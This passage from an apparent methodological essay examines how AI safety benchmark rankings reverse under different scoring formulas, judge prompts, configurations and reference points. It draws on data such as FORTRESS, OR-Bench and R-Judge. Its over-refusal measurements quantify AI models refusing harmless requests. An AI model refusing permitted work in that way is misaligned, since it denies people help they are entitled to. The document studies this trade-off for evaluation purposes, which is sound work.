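| 0.5/0.4/0.1 | 0.608 | 0.619 |
| Business only | 0.440 | 0.398 |

The published totals imply reliability scores of about 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so of the two main components, Gemini is better on business and GPT on reliability. Most other pairs don't conflict this way, because models that do better at business also tend to be more reliable.

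Across the 26 models in FORTRESS, Spearman's rho between the risk and over-refusal rankings is −0.78, so models that give fewer harmful answers usually refuse more harmless requests. The choice of weight or formula therefore matters much more for FORTRESS than for StoreBench.

### How adding a model can reorder two others

An evaluator who does not trust the scales can rank the models on each score separately and average the ranks. This assumes that the size of the gaps between scores does not matter. On the full FORTRESS table, Claude 4 Opus (thinking) and Llama 3.1 70B tie for first with an average rank of 8, although their risk scores are 24.76 and 44.18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 also tie, at 13.5, because each ranks first on one score and last on the other.

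Another weakness of average rank is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on the first three of five tests and B beats A on the last two, so A has the better average rank. Now add model C, which is worse than B on every test but better than A on the last two. B's average rank is now 1.6 and A's is 1.8, so B ranks ahead of A even though neither model's results have changed.

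| Model | Ranks on the five tests before C | Average | Ranks after C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now ranks ahead of A, although neither model's scores have changed and C is worse than B. C affects the ranking only because it scores between B and A on two tests, which makes A's losses to B on those tests look larger.

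The same could happen on FORTRESS. Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) has an average rank of 12 and o3 has 13. The September chart contains seven newer models with risk scores between theirs. If the table included those seven, o3 would move ahead unless at least five of them also had over-refusal scores between the two models' scores.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in results from HELM, a large collection of language model tests. For one history exam, they ranked 15 older models by accuracy, speed and brevity and averaged the ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 and slower than GPT-3.5, but faster than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found reversals like this in 44 of 57 subjects.

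Comparing models two at a time avoids this problem. Model A beats model B if it does better on more of the measures, regardless of which other models are included. But the results can form a cycle. On a formal logic exam, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two measures to one. Cycles are uncommon when the measures largely agree. Gordienko and colleagues found a consistent order in every test that used three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

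With two scores, as on FORTRESS, majority voting gives the same result as Pareto dominance except when models have equal scores. When neither model dominates the other, each wins one vote, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 tie.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in the theory of voting from 1950, shows that no method based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. With at least three models, no method can guarantee all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

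- the overall order is consistent, without cycles
- a model that ranks higher on every test also ranks higher overall
- no single test always decides the result
- the order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.

Average rank fails the last condition, and majority voting fails the first. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use the scores themselves, but these methods require assuming that a point on one test is comparable to a point on another.

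### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how serious these problems are in practice. They studied 18 multi-task benchmarks of language and image models. They defined diversity as one minus Kendall's W, so a higher value means the tasks rank the models less consistently.

Seven of the benchmarks average their tasks' scores. To test these, Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it works like reducing the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that altered the overall ranking most:

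| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |

Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings (correlation 0.96). The other 11 benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one another, which gives the same order as average rank. For these, Zhang and Hardt looked for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top 20%. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, but in more than half of these benchmarks at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

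These are worst cases, because the search could reduce a task's influence to as little as about 1% of its original level, which few evaluators would do. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, since reweighting can reorder models only when the tasks rank them differently. The experiments show that real benchmarks combine diversity with stability no better than a simple mixture of identical and random tasks would.

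A safety score that includes over-refusal falls on the diverse side of this trade-off. Kendall's W for the two FORTRESS rankings is about 0.11, which gives a diversity of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.5 for two unrelated rankings. If over-refusal were dropped, changing the weights would no longer affect the ranking, but a program that refuses everything would rank first.

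## How to test a ranking for reversal

If there are several defensible ways to score two models, an evaluator can check by counting whether the choice of scoring method changes which model ranks higher. This works for any of the choices discussed so far, including the formula, the judge and the weights. Li and colleagues introduced the method in *SafetyRepro*, where they applied it to the harness.

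### Counting the configurations

A configuration is one complete set of choices, such as a particular prompt template, sampling temperature and scoring method. On a list C of admissible configurations, fixed in advance, let N₊ be the number that favour model A, N₋ the number that favour B, and N₀ the number of ties. The earlier definition then becomes

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|, where |C| = N₊ + N₋ + N₀.

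Li and colleagues state that the flip rate is zero exactly when no two configurations on the list rank the pair in strictly opposite orders. This follows directly from the definition.

The test checks for Pareto dominance, with configurations in place of objectives. If the flip rate is zero and at least one configuration is not a tie, one model dominates the other.

A published order can change even when the flip rate is zero, because a flip rate of zero allows ties. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of social bias, every pair of models had a flip rate of zero once Li and colleagues removed one prompt template. The remaining nine configurations still produced two different orders of the three models, because the software broke ties alphabetically. A flip rate of zero also does not show that the order would hold for a new set of questions, or that it is correct, since all the configurations may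 share the same flaw.

High flip rates are hard to interpret when the list is short. With four configurations and no ties, the rate can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and a 2–2 split gives the maximum of 0.5. When Li and colleagues cut their list to four configurations, four of the five benchmarks had a pair at 0.5. This confirms that reversals exist but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

### Three small models and 612 scores

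Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 292 to 295 questions from each of five benchmarks. Four prompt templates, three sampling settings and three numbers of worked examples gave 36 configurations in which the model wrote its answer. Another 12 used log-probability scoring, which takes the answer option with the highest probability under the model. One of the benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, works only with those 12, so the grid contains 612 scores.

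For each benchmark, the table gives the flip rate of the least stable of the three model pairs and how many different rankings of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Log-probability only | Core settings only | Orders reached, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.407 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.407 | 4 |
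| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 0 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations reverse the majority order for one pair. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orders by choosing among the admissible settings.

The core settings leave out the highest sampling temperature, 0.7, and a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, because Li and colleagues could not trace either to a default for these benchmarks. Most of the reversals remain without them. XSTest still produces five of its six orders, and the sixth appears only at the high temperature. The reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappear because they all depend on the step-by-step template.

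On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations of log-probability scoring rank the three models in the same order, so a laboratory that used only this method would see a stable ranking. In a check on random subsets of the questions, log-probability scoring put Mistral first and Yi last, while written answers to the plainest prompt put Yi first by at least 15 points. The combined figure of 0.479 shows how much an evaluator free to choose either method can influence the result, but it overstates how unstable each method is by itself.

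Some of the other reversals may be less meaningful. With 295 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and Li and colleagues did not test whether each lead was larger than chance would explain. On ToxiGen and XSTest, all three models have the same lowest score, 50.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, so some of the admissible configurations probably failed to measure the models at all.

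Rankings may be steadier for larger models on some benchmarks but not on others. Across four configurations, XSTest scores spanned 34.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 6.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the span grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points. Two sizes of Yi showed the same pattern.

### Applying the count to twelve judge prompts

Zhang published the six models' harmful rates under 12 judge prompts, so we can calculate a flip rate for every pair of models. The last column gives the share of Zhang's resampled benchmarks in which at least two prompts rank the pair in different orders.

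| Safer model under most prompts | Other model | Prompts for, against, tied | Flip rate | Resamples with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | 9, 2, 1 | 0.17 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11, 1, 0 | 0.08 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 11, 0, 1 | 0 | 55.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | GPT-4.1 | 11, 0, 1 | 0 | 51.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | Kimi K2.5 | 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 16.5% |
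| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 11.1% |

The other eight pairs have a flip rate of zero and reverse in at most 1% of resamples.

For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the flip rate is min(9, 2)/12, or 0.17. Two evaluators who picked different prompts at random would reach opposite verdicts more often, with probability 2 × 9 × 2/(12 × 11), or 27%.

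GPT-4.1 is at least as safe as Kimi K2.5 under all 12 prompts, yet more than half of the resamples contain a reversal. The two models tie at 3.9% under one prompt, and GPT-4.1 leads by only 0.7 points under another. Redrawing the 400 requests can easily put Kimi K2.5 ahead under one of these prompts, and the resample then counts as a reversal because GPT-4.1 stays ahead under other prompts, where it leads by up to 12.5 points.

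Because Zhang's responses stayed fixed, any reversal that the flip rate counts must come from the judge prompt or from random variation in the judge. The bootstrap also changes the requests, so its reversals can come from sampling noise. More requests would help settle the order of GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 under the prompts where they are close. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more requests might only confirm that the order depends on the prompt.

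A positive flip rate does not prove that a reversal would recur with new requests. GLM-5 was safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.8 points under one prompt and by 0.2 points, less than one response in 400, under another. The 1.8-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two models' results are independent. The prompt's wording clearly affected the gap, which ranged from 7.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's favour to 1.8 points in GLM-5's, but these data cannot establish that GLM-5 would be safer under any of the prompts on a larger benchmark.

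### Testing for a reversal larger than noise

A stricter test accepts a reversal only if A leads B significantly in one condition and B leads A significantly in another. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) used this test. Because both results must be significant, the p-value for the pair is the larger of the two. The paper then corrected for the number of pairs.

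One study compared the scores that six judge models gave to the same software work in eight languages, and found significant reversals in seven of the 15 pairs of judges. GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

For each pair of models, the test was run on the two languages that showed the strongest reversal in the scores, but the correction covered only the number of pairs, which makes the p-values too small. A simple remedy is to multiply each p-value by the number of conditions searched, which is eight here. The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 would remain significant, with an adjusted p-value of about one in ten million. The reversal between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not significant even without this extra correction.

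Failing the test does not show that an order is stable. Medical researchers have a similar problem with qualitative interactions, where one treatment is better for some patients and the other is better for the rest. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes two common tests for them as biased and not very powerful. A third category between a proven reversal and a proven order is therefore useful. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair "statistically unresolved" if the confidence interval for the difference between the models includes zero.

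Judges add noise even at temperature 0. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general ability. Repeating the same setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point, but that was enough to place GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in three identical runs. A reversal after a change of judge prompt is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the changes between identical runs. In Yorke's tests, this variation ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts depending on the setup, so each setup needs its own repeat.

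### From pairs to a published ranking

When some pairs reverse, a single numbered list is too precise, and one alternative is to publish groups. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 entries in their snapshot. They resampled the tasks, found the range of ranks that covered each entry in at least 80% of the resamples, and grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges shared a rank. Thirteen entries fell into the top group, and the two tied leaders each had a range from first to sixth.

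An ordinary bootstrap can mislead when models are nearly tied, because it treats the observed gap as the true one, though it is partly luck. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing only 268 tasks in each resample. Smaller samples are noisier, so a small observed gap has less influence on the resampled ranks.

Grouping models can hide differences that the data support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reverses with both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which suggests grouping all three, but Kimi K2.5 is safer than GLM-5 under every prompt. A partial order keeps this information by ranking only the pairs that the evidence can order. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) builds one from pairs in which one model's lead is statistically certain enough, then uses it to work out each model's possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models known to be better, and its worst is the total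 number of models minus the number known to be worse.

For Zhang's six models, the possible ranks depend on how much evidence the evaluator requires:

| Model | No strict reversal among the 12 prompts | Reversal in at most 1% of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
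| DeepSeek V3 | 6 | 6 |

The middle column shows how the models rank on these 400 requests, and the last column is a cautious guide to how they would rank on similar requests. DeepSeek V3 is the least safe of the six by either standard, but the evidence that MiniMax M2 is the safest is much weaker.

### A reporting procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who publishes a safety ranking:

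1. Before scoring the models, list the configurations and explain why each is admissible. Use separate lists for methods that measure different things.
2. Score every model under every configuration, and repeat each configuration unchanged to measure the noise.
3. For each pair of models, report N₊, N₋, N₀ and the flip rate. Resample the questions to put an interval around the flip rate, using the same resampled questions for all models and configurations.
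4. Where pairs reverse or remain unresolved, publish groups or a partial order instead of single ranks.
5. Disclose the judge model and its version, its full prompt and threshold, the harness, the treatment of unreadable outputs, and any settings that stayed fixed.

A report has to disclose its evaluation software as well as its settings. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA in three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and the model scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages presented or scored the answers differently, and each drew its own sample of questions. Li and colleagues also found eight errors in their own code, one of which had cut the question off the end of long prompts. Correcting the errors changed one score by 51 points.

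The procedure takes the least work when only the judge or formula changes, because the evaluator can reuse the models' responses. Changing the template or sampling settings means running every model again.

### Who chooses the list

The main objection to this procedure is that whoever chooses the configurations controls the result. A developer could leave out the configurations that favour a rival, or pad the list with near-copies of those that favour its own model. For example, adding 36 prompts that all favoured Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Zhang's 12 would reduce the flip rate between that model and GLM-5 from 0.17 to 0.04. A critic could include poor configurations to create reversals.

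In the hypervolume example with two sets of three solutions, the majority verdict depends on which reference points are tested. Set B wins when the reference point r is below 4/3, and set A wins when it is above. B therefore wins three times out of four when r is 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2, while A wins three times out of four when r is 1.1, 2, 5 and 10. The flip rate is 0.25 for both lists, but the majority verdicts are opposite, so the majority verdict should not be used to decide which set is better.

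Li and colleagues acknowledge that whoever selects the configurations can game the result. They fixed their own list in advance but decided afterwards which pairs to highlight. Fixing a list in advance offers limited protection if the developer has already tested the models in private. They suggest that an authority other than the party making the safety claim should govern any official version of their disclosure form.

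Psychologists face a similar problem when they analyse the same data in many ways. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) recommend asking whether the options are equivalent, whether some are clearly better, or whether nobody knows. Analysts can include equivalent options together, but they should leave out inferior ones and label the analysis as exploratory when they are uncertain. Otherwise, poor analyses can quickly outnumber good ones. For example, five choices with two options each produce 32 configurations, and only one is sound if each choice has only one justified option.

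Tracing a setting to common practice, as Li and colleagues did, does not meet this standard, because common practice may be poor. A rule set in advance could exclude configurations in which every model scores at chance level.

The objection weakens a claim that a ranking is stable more than a claim that it reverses. Two defensible configurations that rank a pair of models differently are enough to show a reversal, and adding more configurations cannot bring the flip rate back to zero. A claim of stability depends on the whole list, because one omitted configuration could reverse the pair. Publishing every model's score under every configuration, as Zhang did, lets readers remove the configurations they reject and recount the reversals.

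## What changes when there is no known Pareto front

A flip rate compares two models with each other, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing how good a model could be. IGD measures distance from the Pareto front, so it can't be calculated the same way. The designers of a test problem know where its front is, but nobody knows the lowest rate of harmful answers that a model could achieve at each rate of over-refusal. This limits how much AI safety can borrow from EMO.

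### Why DTLZ has a known front

The designers of the DTLZ problems wrote the front into the formulas. In DTLZ2, some variables set a solution's direction from the ideal point, and the rest feed a distance function g, which is never negative. The objective values always satisfy

f₁² + … + fₘ² = (1 + g)².

A solution with g = 0 is on the front, and one with g = 0.3 is 0.3 away from it. Ishibuchi and colleagues could therefore place 10,000 reference points exactly on the front before running any algorithm.

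A safety benchmark with a fixed set of prompts also has a known best result, but it is trivial. A program that memorized the answer key could refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, making no errors of either kind, but it would be useless on any other request. The front that matters covers requests outside the benchmark. Some trade-off there is probably unavoidable, because a student and a poisoner can send the same question about a toxin. The front's position also depends on which models count as feasible, for example any possible program or only those that developers can train with current methods.

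### A front made from the tested models

An evaluator could instead treat the non-dominated models in a test as the front. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did this in an audit of open-weight models released between 2023 and early 2025. They used OR-Bench to measure over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully). They did not calculate distances from the front, but these can be calculated from their published rates.

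A single model's IGD is its average distance from the members of the front. The last two columns below give this distance when the evaluator leaves out Qwen-2.5-32B and when it includes that model. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | IGD without Qwen-2.5-32B | IGD with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 7.742 | 6.895 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 4.598 | 6.897 |
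| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% | 5.466 | 6.904 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% | 6.051 | 6.971 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% | – | 6.895 |

Without Qwen-2.5-32B, the front consists of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Qwen-2.5-32B dominates the last two, so adding it reduces the front to Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. This reverses the order of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither model's scores have changed. The order still reverses if the evaluator first rescales both rates to run from 0 to 1 on the front.

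The distances are also a poor guide to safety. Qwen-2.5-72B dominates Yi-1.5-34B but has the worse IGD in both columns. Mistral-7B, which answered 13.79% of the harmful prompts, ties with Qwen-2.5-32B, which answered none of them harmfully. The two points on a two-point front always tie, because each is at distance zero from itself and equally far from the other. A single model cannot be near both ends of the front, as a set of solutions can.

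IGD+ would rank these five models more sensibly, because it does not penalize Qwen-2.5-72B for being better than Mistral-7B on harm. The ranking would still depend on which models are in the test. Suppose model A scores (0, 4) and model B scores (3, 0), where lower is better on both. If these two form the front, A has an IGD+ of 2 and B has 1.5. Adding a third non-dominated model at (1, 3.5) changes these to 1.5 and 1.67, so A moves ahead.

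### Practical optimization problems also lack a known front

Optimization researchers could reply that they seldom have the true front either. *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2021) notes that the front is known for artificial test problems but generally unknown otherwise. Researchers usually substitute a best-known front, which they build by pooling all the algorithms' solutions and keeping the non-dominated ones. *HEMO* (2026) does this when an exact front is unavailable. Li and colleagues, in their review of search-based software engineering, found that most studies that measured distance from a front did the same, though many did not say which front they had used.

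Best-known fronts can be badly out of date. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) tested language models that choose and configure optimization algorithms for engineering problems. One problem, designing a car to protect its occupants in a side impact, came with a published reference front of 65 points. Every algorithm and every language model tested produced results that dominated this front, so Mashak and Schrum replaced it with one pooled from their own runs.

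A missing front does not by itself separate AI safety from practical optimization, but pooling works much better when solutions are easy to produce. On the car problem, the reported runs alone allowed 850,000 evaluations of candidate designs, and Mashak and Schrum pooled further runs, whereas the OR-Bench front comes from 22 models. In Ambrosini's building study, removing the main contributor's solutions from the front barely changed the ranking, but adding one model to the OR-Bench front removed two of its three members.

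An EMO algorithm searches for the whole range of trade-offs, while a developer trains a model for many purposes and releases a few versions. A gap in the Pareto front of tested models may therefore mean only that nobody has tried to build a model with those trade-offs.

The missing front matters less to a buyer. If the feasible options are the models on sale today, the non-dominated ones are the true front, apart from measurement errors. The buyer can discard any model that another beats on every measure that matters. This front does not show how close any model comes to the safest one that someone could build, and it needs updating whenever a developer releases a new model.

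### The hypervolume of a single model

Hypervolume does not need a front, only a reference point. For one model with two scores, it is the area of a rectangle:

HV = (r₁ − risk) × (r₂ − over-refusal).

With the reference point at (100, 100), this ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean discussed earlier. Other reference points rank different models first among the 26 on the FORTRESS leaderboard. The last column shows how many points of over-refusal are worth one point of risk for a small change in o3's scores.

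| Reference point (risk, over-refusal) | Model with the highest hypervolume | Value of one point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | o3 | 1.10 |
| (100, 50) | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.51 |
| (100, 25) | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 0.21 |
| (25, 100) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 |

With the reference point at (100, 25), a model that refuses a quarter of harmless requests gets a hypervolume of zero, however safe it is. With the reference point at (25, 100), a model with a risk score of 25 gets zero, however few harmless requests it refuses. Choosing between them is a judgement about what is tolerable, and that choice determines which model wins.

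The EMO guidelines for placing the reference point do not help because they start from the nadir point, which nobody can locate without the front. The rule r = 1 + 1/H also requires a set of solutions. For a single model, H is zero, so r is undefined.

### One model can occupy many points

An evaluator can get a set of points from one model by varying its settings. For example, a filter in front of the model can block any request whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so testing several thresholds traces a curve. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can have a similar effect.

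*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) shows how much such additions can matter. The paper measured over-refusal under several defences, including Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Self-Reminder's effect varied widely across models and datasets, so an evaluator cannot assume that a defence will shift every model by the same amount. Another defence, Self-Paraphrase, led to the fewest refusals but gave weaker protection.

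A ranking at default settings may therefore reflect developers' choice of settings more than differences between the models. Suppose that model A gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, while model B scores 5% and 12%, so neither dominates the other. A stricter filter could move A to 4% and 10%, which dominates B's default, while a looser filter could move B to 9% and 4%, which dominates A's default.

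Testing a range of settings would make the comparison much closer to EMO, and hypervolume could then summarize each model's curve. For a fair comparison, evaluators would need to test each model at the same number of settings, just as EMO researchers compare solution sets of the same size. The result would be useful to a company that can tune the filter. A chatbot user gets only the setting the developer chose, so the rest of the curve is of no use to them.

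### Computed objectives and inferred harm

On a test problem such as DTLZ2, a computer calculates the objectives exactly. In practical problems, it may calculate only an approximation of what the engineer cares about. One of Mashak and Schrum's problems is to design a molecule that blocks an enzyme of the virus that causes Covid-19, using a program that predicts how strongly each molecule binds. The score for a given molecule is always the same, but it is still a prediction. Ambrosini's fast building model predicted the full simulation's results poorly for two of its three objectives. For daylight, always predicting the simulation's average value would have been more accurate.

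Even so, each optimizer in these studies received the same values for the same design. An error could still favour an algorithm that searches where the approximation overrates designs, but the error did not depend on which algorithm had proposed the design. A judge's errors can depend on which model wrote the response, as the experiments on judges showed.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Across the models and benchmarks, the correlation between the judges' results was 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. On ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. On a plot of the two rates, the choice of judge therefore strongly affects a model's position on the harm axis but only slightly affects its position on the over-refusal axis. Both judges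 were also among the models tested. The rates in the OR-Bench table come from Llama-3.3-70B's judgments, and that model is itself on the front when Qwen-2.5-32B is absent.

To see which judge was more accurate, one of the researchers labelled 50 responses on which the judges reportedly disagreed. These labels matched Llama-3.3-70B's in 47 cases and Qwen-2.5-32B's in 41. This check does not settle the question, because the two counts add up to 88, and they could total at most 50 if the judges had disagreed on every response.

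Sampling adds uncertainty. The published error margins imply that OR-Bench contains about 650 harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers to them could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 0.5%. Small samples can also hide dominance. Suppose model A's true failure rate is 9% on both harmful and harmless prompts, model B's is 11% on both, and each model answers 400 prompts of each kind. A will have the lower measured failure rate on both kinds only about two thirds of the time.

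### Disagreement about what to measure

Different engineers might also choose different objectives. But once they decide to minimize energy demand, there is little dispute about what a kilowatt-hour is. In AI safety, people disagree about both which harms to include and what counts as an instance of each.

Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as "normative rather than descriptive", meaning that they judge models against a standard of what is acceptable as well as recording what models do. In their example, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but an evaluator might judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. They recommend stating whose values decide what counts as harm, such as those of experts, policymakers or affected communities. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed base their definitions or measures on an established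 framework, external regulations or societal standards.

Using official rules makes the choice of risk categories easier to inspect but does not remove it. AIR 2024, a benchmark in Yu and colleagues' review, takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its makers compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the most comprehensive covered only 71% of the detailed categories. Missing topics included automated decision-making and some kinds of discrimination. AIR 2024 in turn provides little information about risks that regulators and companies have not yet identified.

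People may also rate the same response differently. Yu and colleagues argue that if demographic groups consistently differ in their ratings of harm, evaluators should treat the difference as information. Averaging the ratings would hide this difference, while reporting each group's ratings separately would add objectives and make dominance rarer. If the rankings on k objectives were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one of two models dominates the other would be 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, or 50% for two objectives, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Safety measures are often correlated, so the decline would usually be slower in practice.

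Adding an objective can remove dominance but cannot reverse it, because the dominated model is still worse on at least one of the original objectives. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-32B dominates Qwen-2.5-72B. If the evaluator adds over-refusal on XSTest, where the 32B model's rate is 0.44% and the 72B model's is 0.00%, neither dominates, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Which pairs a formula can reverse

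One result from optimization without a known Pareto front also applies to AI safety rankings. If two scoring rules use the same measured objectives, and each gives a strictly better score whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, they can rank two systems in opposite orders only when neither system dominates the other.

Suppose that higher scores are better and that model A dominates model B. The condition then gives F(A) > F(B) and G(A) > G(B), so the product (F(A) − F(B)) × (G(A) − G(B)) is positive. A strict reversal requires a negative product, so if F and G reverse a pair, neither model can dominate the other.

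Two models can also swap order under two rules of this kind whenever neither dominates the other, unless they tie on every objective. A weighted mean ranks A first if nearly all the weight is on an objective where A leads, and B first if nearly all the weight is on an objective where B leads. This does not show that both sets of weights are defensible.

With two objectives and no ties, the dominated pairs are the concordant pairs in Kendall's tau, so their share of all pairs is (1 + tau)/2. If two safety scores are unrelated, about half the pairs keep their order under any change of formula. This may be common. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a Spearman's rho of −0.10 between over-refusal and safety violations across 72 models. Within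 families of models that rarely broke the rules, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. A buyer choosing between versions from one developer may therefore face a larger share of pairs that can reverse than a buyer comparing the whole market.

### The result applied to R-Judge

On R-Judge, balanced accuracy always satisfies the condition, and F1 satisfies it when a model catches at least one unsafe trace, as all the models here do.

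In the rounded scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models, one model dominates the other in about 35 of the 153 pairs. F1 and balanced accuracy rank all of these pairs in the same order. They rank about 28 of the remaining 118 pairs in opposite orders, and in each of the 28, F1 ranks the model with the higher recall first.

This pattern follows from the formulas. Balanced accuracy treats a point of recall and a point of specificity as equal. Under F1, for a small change, a point of recall is worth

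(π + (1 − π)(1 − S)) / ((1 − π)R)

points of specificity, where π is the share of unsafe traces, R is recall and S is specificity. For the 18 models, this ranges from about 1.5 to 3.4. On R-Judge it can never fall below π/(1 − π), or 1.11, so F1 always values recall more than balanced accuracy does.

These reversals resemble those caused by moving the hypervolume's reference point. F1 and balanced accuracy both respect dominance and differ only in how they weight the two kinds of error. A user who cares more about missed dangers has reason to prefer the F1 ranking, and one who cares equally about false alarms has reason to prefer balanced accuracy. No such preference could justify IGD's ranking of Yi-1.5-34B above Qwen-2.5-72B, which has lower rates of both errors.

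The result does not cover a new judge, prompt set or harness, because each of these changes the measured objectives. An evaluator can extend it to several judges by treating each harm category under each judge as a separate objective. If A dominates B on this longer list, no weighting of the categories and judges can put B ahead on those measurements. In many pairs, however, neither will dominate the other.
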